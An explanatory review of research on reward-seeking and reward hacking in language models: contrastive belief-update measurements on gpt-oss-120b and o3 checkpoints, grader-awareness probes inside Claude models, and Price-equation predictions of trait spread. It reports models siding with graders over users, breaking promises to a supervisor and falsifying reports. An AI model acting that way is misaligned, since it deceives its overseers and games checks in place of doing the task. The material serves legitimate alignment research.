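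Performance on the true goal would have been a poor warning here, because a weaker agent that can't yet block the junction may improve on both the reward and the true goal. Its internal mechanism wouldn't necessarily contain any part of the blocking strategy either, though Pan and colleagues didn't examine the agents' internals. Comparing average speeds doesn't require an agent, so analysing the reward could reveal a shortcut that analysing the weak agent couldn't, at least in a task simple enough for a person to think of the strategy.

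Pan and colleagues also proposed detecting harmful strategies by comparing a new agent's behaviour with that of a trusted, weaker one. This method uses the weaker agent as a reference for normal behaviour, so it can flag a change after it happens but doesn't predict it.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Language models can exploit a reward more generally by working out what the automated grader will score highly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward-hacking, or taking unintended actions that earn a high reward. An agent in a boat-racing game that spins in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a reward. A language model is reward-seeking without reward-hacking if it considers cheating on a coding test but decides against it because a grader might detect the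 cheating.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its user behave identically whenever grader and user want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model believes. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of artificial documents in which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the effect is

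$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader: double, users: single})-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader: single, users: double})$$

where $\operatorname{logit}R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The two preferences have to conflict because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt. Models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever they think the evaluator wants to see.

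Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right target in most tests. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users in three of the four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

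### The grader's growing influence on o3

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The increase was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others. The effect changed comparatively little across checkpoints when the conflict was between two of the other authorities. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints learn more from any documents.

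The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. It broke its promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, the late checkpoint's behavior also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader.

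With about 300 attempts for each belief, the difference between 40% and 24% is unlikely to be chance, so the early checkpoint's behavior already depended somewhat on the grader. That difference would have given some warning of the effect, but it would not have predicted how large the effect would become.

Counting how often the early and late checkpoints wrote about the grader or took actions aimed at it would hardly have distinguished them, even though beliefs about the grader affected their honesty very differently. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Earlier work cited by Højmark and colleagues, which used a broader set of measurements, did find that reasoning about graders increased during the same training run.

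The size of the effect also varies between models. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points, while similar training raised Kimi K2.5's shift only from 2 to 15 points. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. So reinforcement learning may not always make a model more reward-seeking. The o3 and Olmo results could both be right, because the two models differ in their training as well as their strength.

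### Signs of the grader inside models

The o3 experiments measured behaviour, but some of Anthropic's findings concern internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that checked for signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 during training. It detected them in about 5% of sampled attempts, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish environments that were easier to cheat in from harder ones. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward, which is good evidence that the representation affected its actions.

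A researcher with an early checkpoint could therefore look for a weak version of this representation before the model's behaviour changes much. However, these findings show only that the representation grew in one model. To predict which representations will matter later, researchers would need to know how often a weak representation at the start of training becomes influential and how often it disappears, as many early mechanisms do.

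### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

There is a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking to grow. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a small mathematical model, imagines that a language model either reasons about reward or doesn't on each attempt at a task. In the simplest form of such a model, if $p$ is the probability that it does, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=r_S-r_L$$

where $r_S$ is the average reward with that reasoning and $r_L$ the average reward without it. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more. But both approaches improve with practice, and if $p$ starts at 1%, the ordinary approach gets 99% of the practice. It may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common.

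Training on many different tasks can change this. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at one task, a trick that works only on that task could be practiced up to 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can be practiced at most ten times, while working out what the grader rewards could help on every task. In the essay's simulations, enough variety made reward-seeking win even when it started very rare, provided that it gave an initial advantage and transferred between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills.

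Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could test whether varied training has the effect predicted in the essay.

The essay's model depends on strong assumptions, which its author acknowledges. It treats reward-seeking as all or nothing and assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. One reader pointed out that a strategy can generalise widely without being reward-seeking, as arithmetic does. More varied training might therefore mostly strengthen useful general skills.

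### Predicting a trait from an early checkpoint

If selection by reward drives these changes, measurements on a weak checkpoint could predict some of them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology for this purpose. Ignoring changes that don't come from selection, the equation is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ measures the trait in each answer, $w$ is how strongly training favours that answer, and bars mark averages. Suppose 20% of a model's answers cater to the grader. These receive an average reward of 0.8, the others receive 0.5, and training favours answers in proportion to their reward. Dividing the covariance, 0.048, by the average reward, 0.56, shows that the share of answers that cater to the grader rises by about 9 percentage points, to 29%.

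A trait can spread without causing higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* gives a small artificial example in which reward depends only on the quality of an action, but a trait that correlates with quality still spreads. The same calculation can use a trait measured in a model's internal activity.

The equation also shows that an early checkpoint can't help if none of its answers have the trait. The covariance is then zero, so the predicted change is zero, however useful the trait would be to a stronger model. This would apply to the agents that couldn't yet block the junction, but not to the early o3 checkpoint, which already followed the grader to some extent.

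Even when the weak model shows a trait, the covariance within its answers can suggest the wrong direction of change. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) used a model from before reinforcement learning to predict whether its answers would soon get longer or shorter. On mathematics problems and logic puzzles, the covariance among answers to the same question was negative, which alone would suggest shorter answers. But the paper's method, which also accounts for how strongly small parameter changes affect the model's output, predicted longer answers.

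When the prompt asked for a direct answer of at most 32 tokens, the method predicted that answers would get shorter, and their average length fell to eight tokens by the fifth training step. Length isn't itself a shortcut, and these predictions cover only the start of training. But they show that a weak model's parameters can contain information about how it will change next that its answers alone would not reveal.
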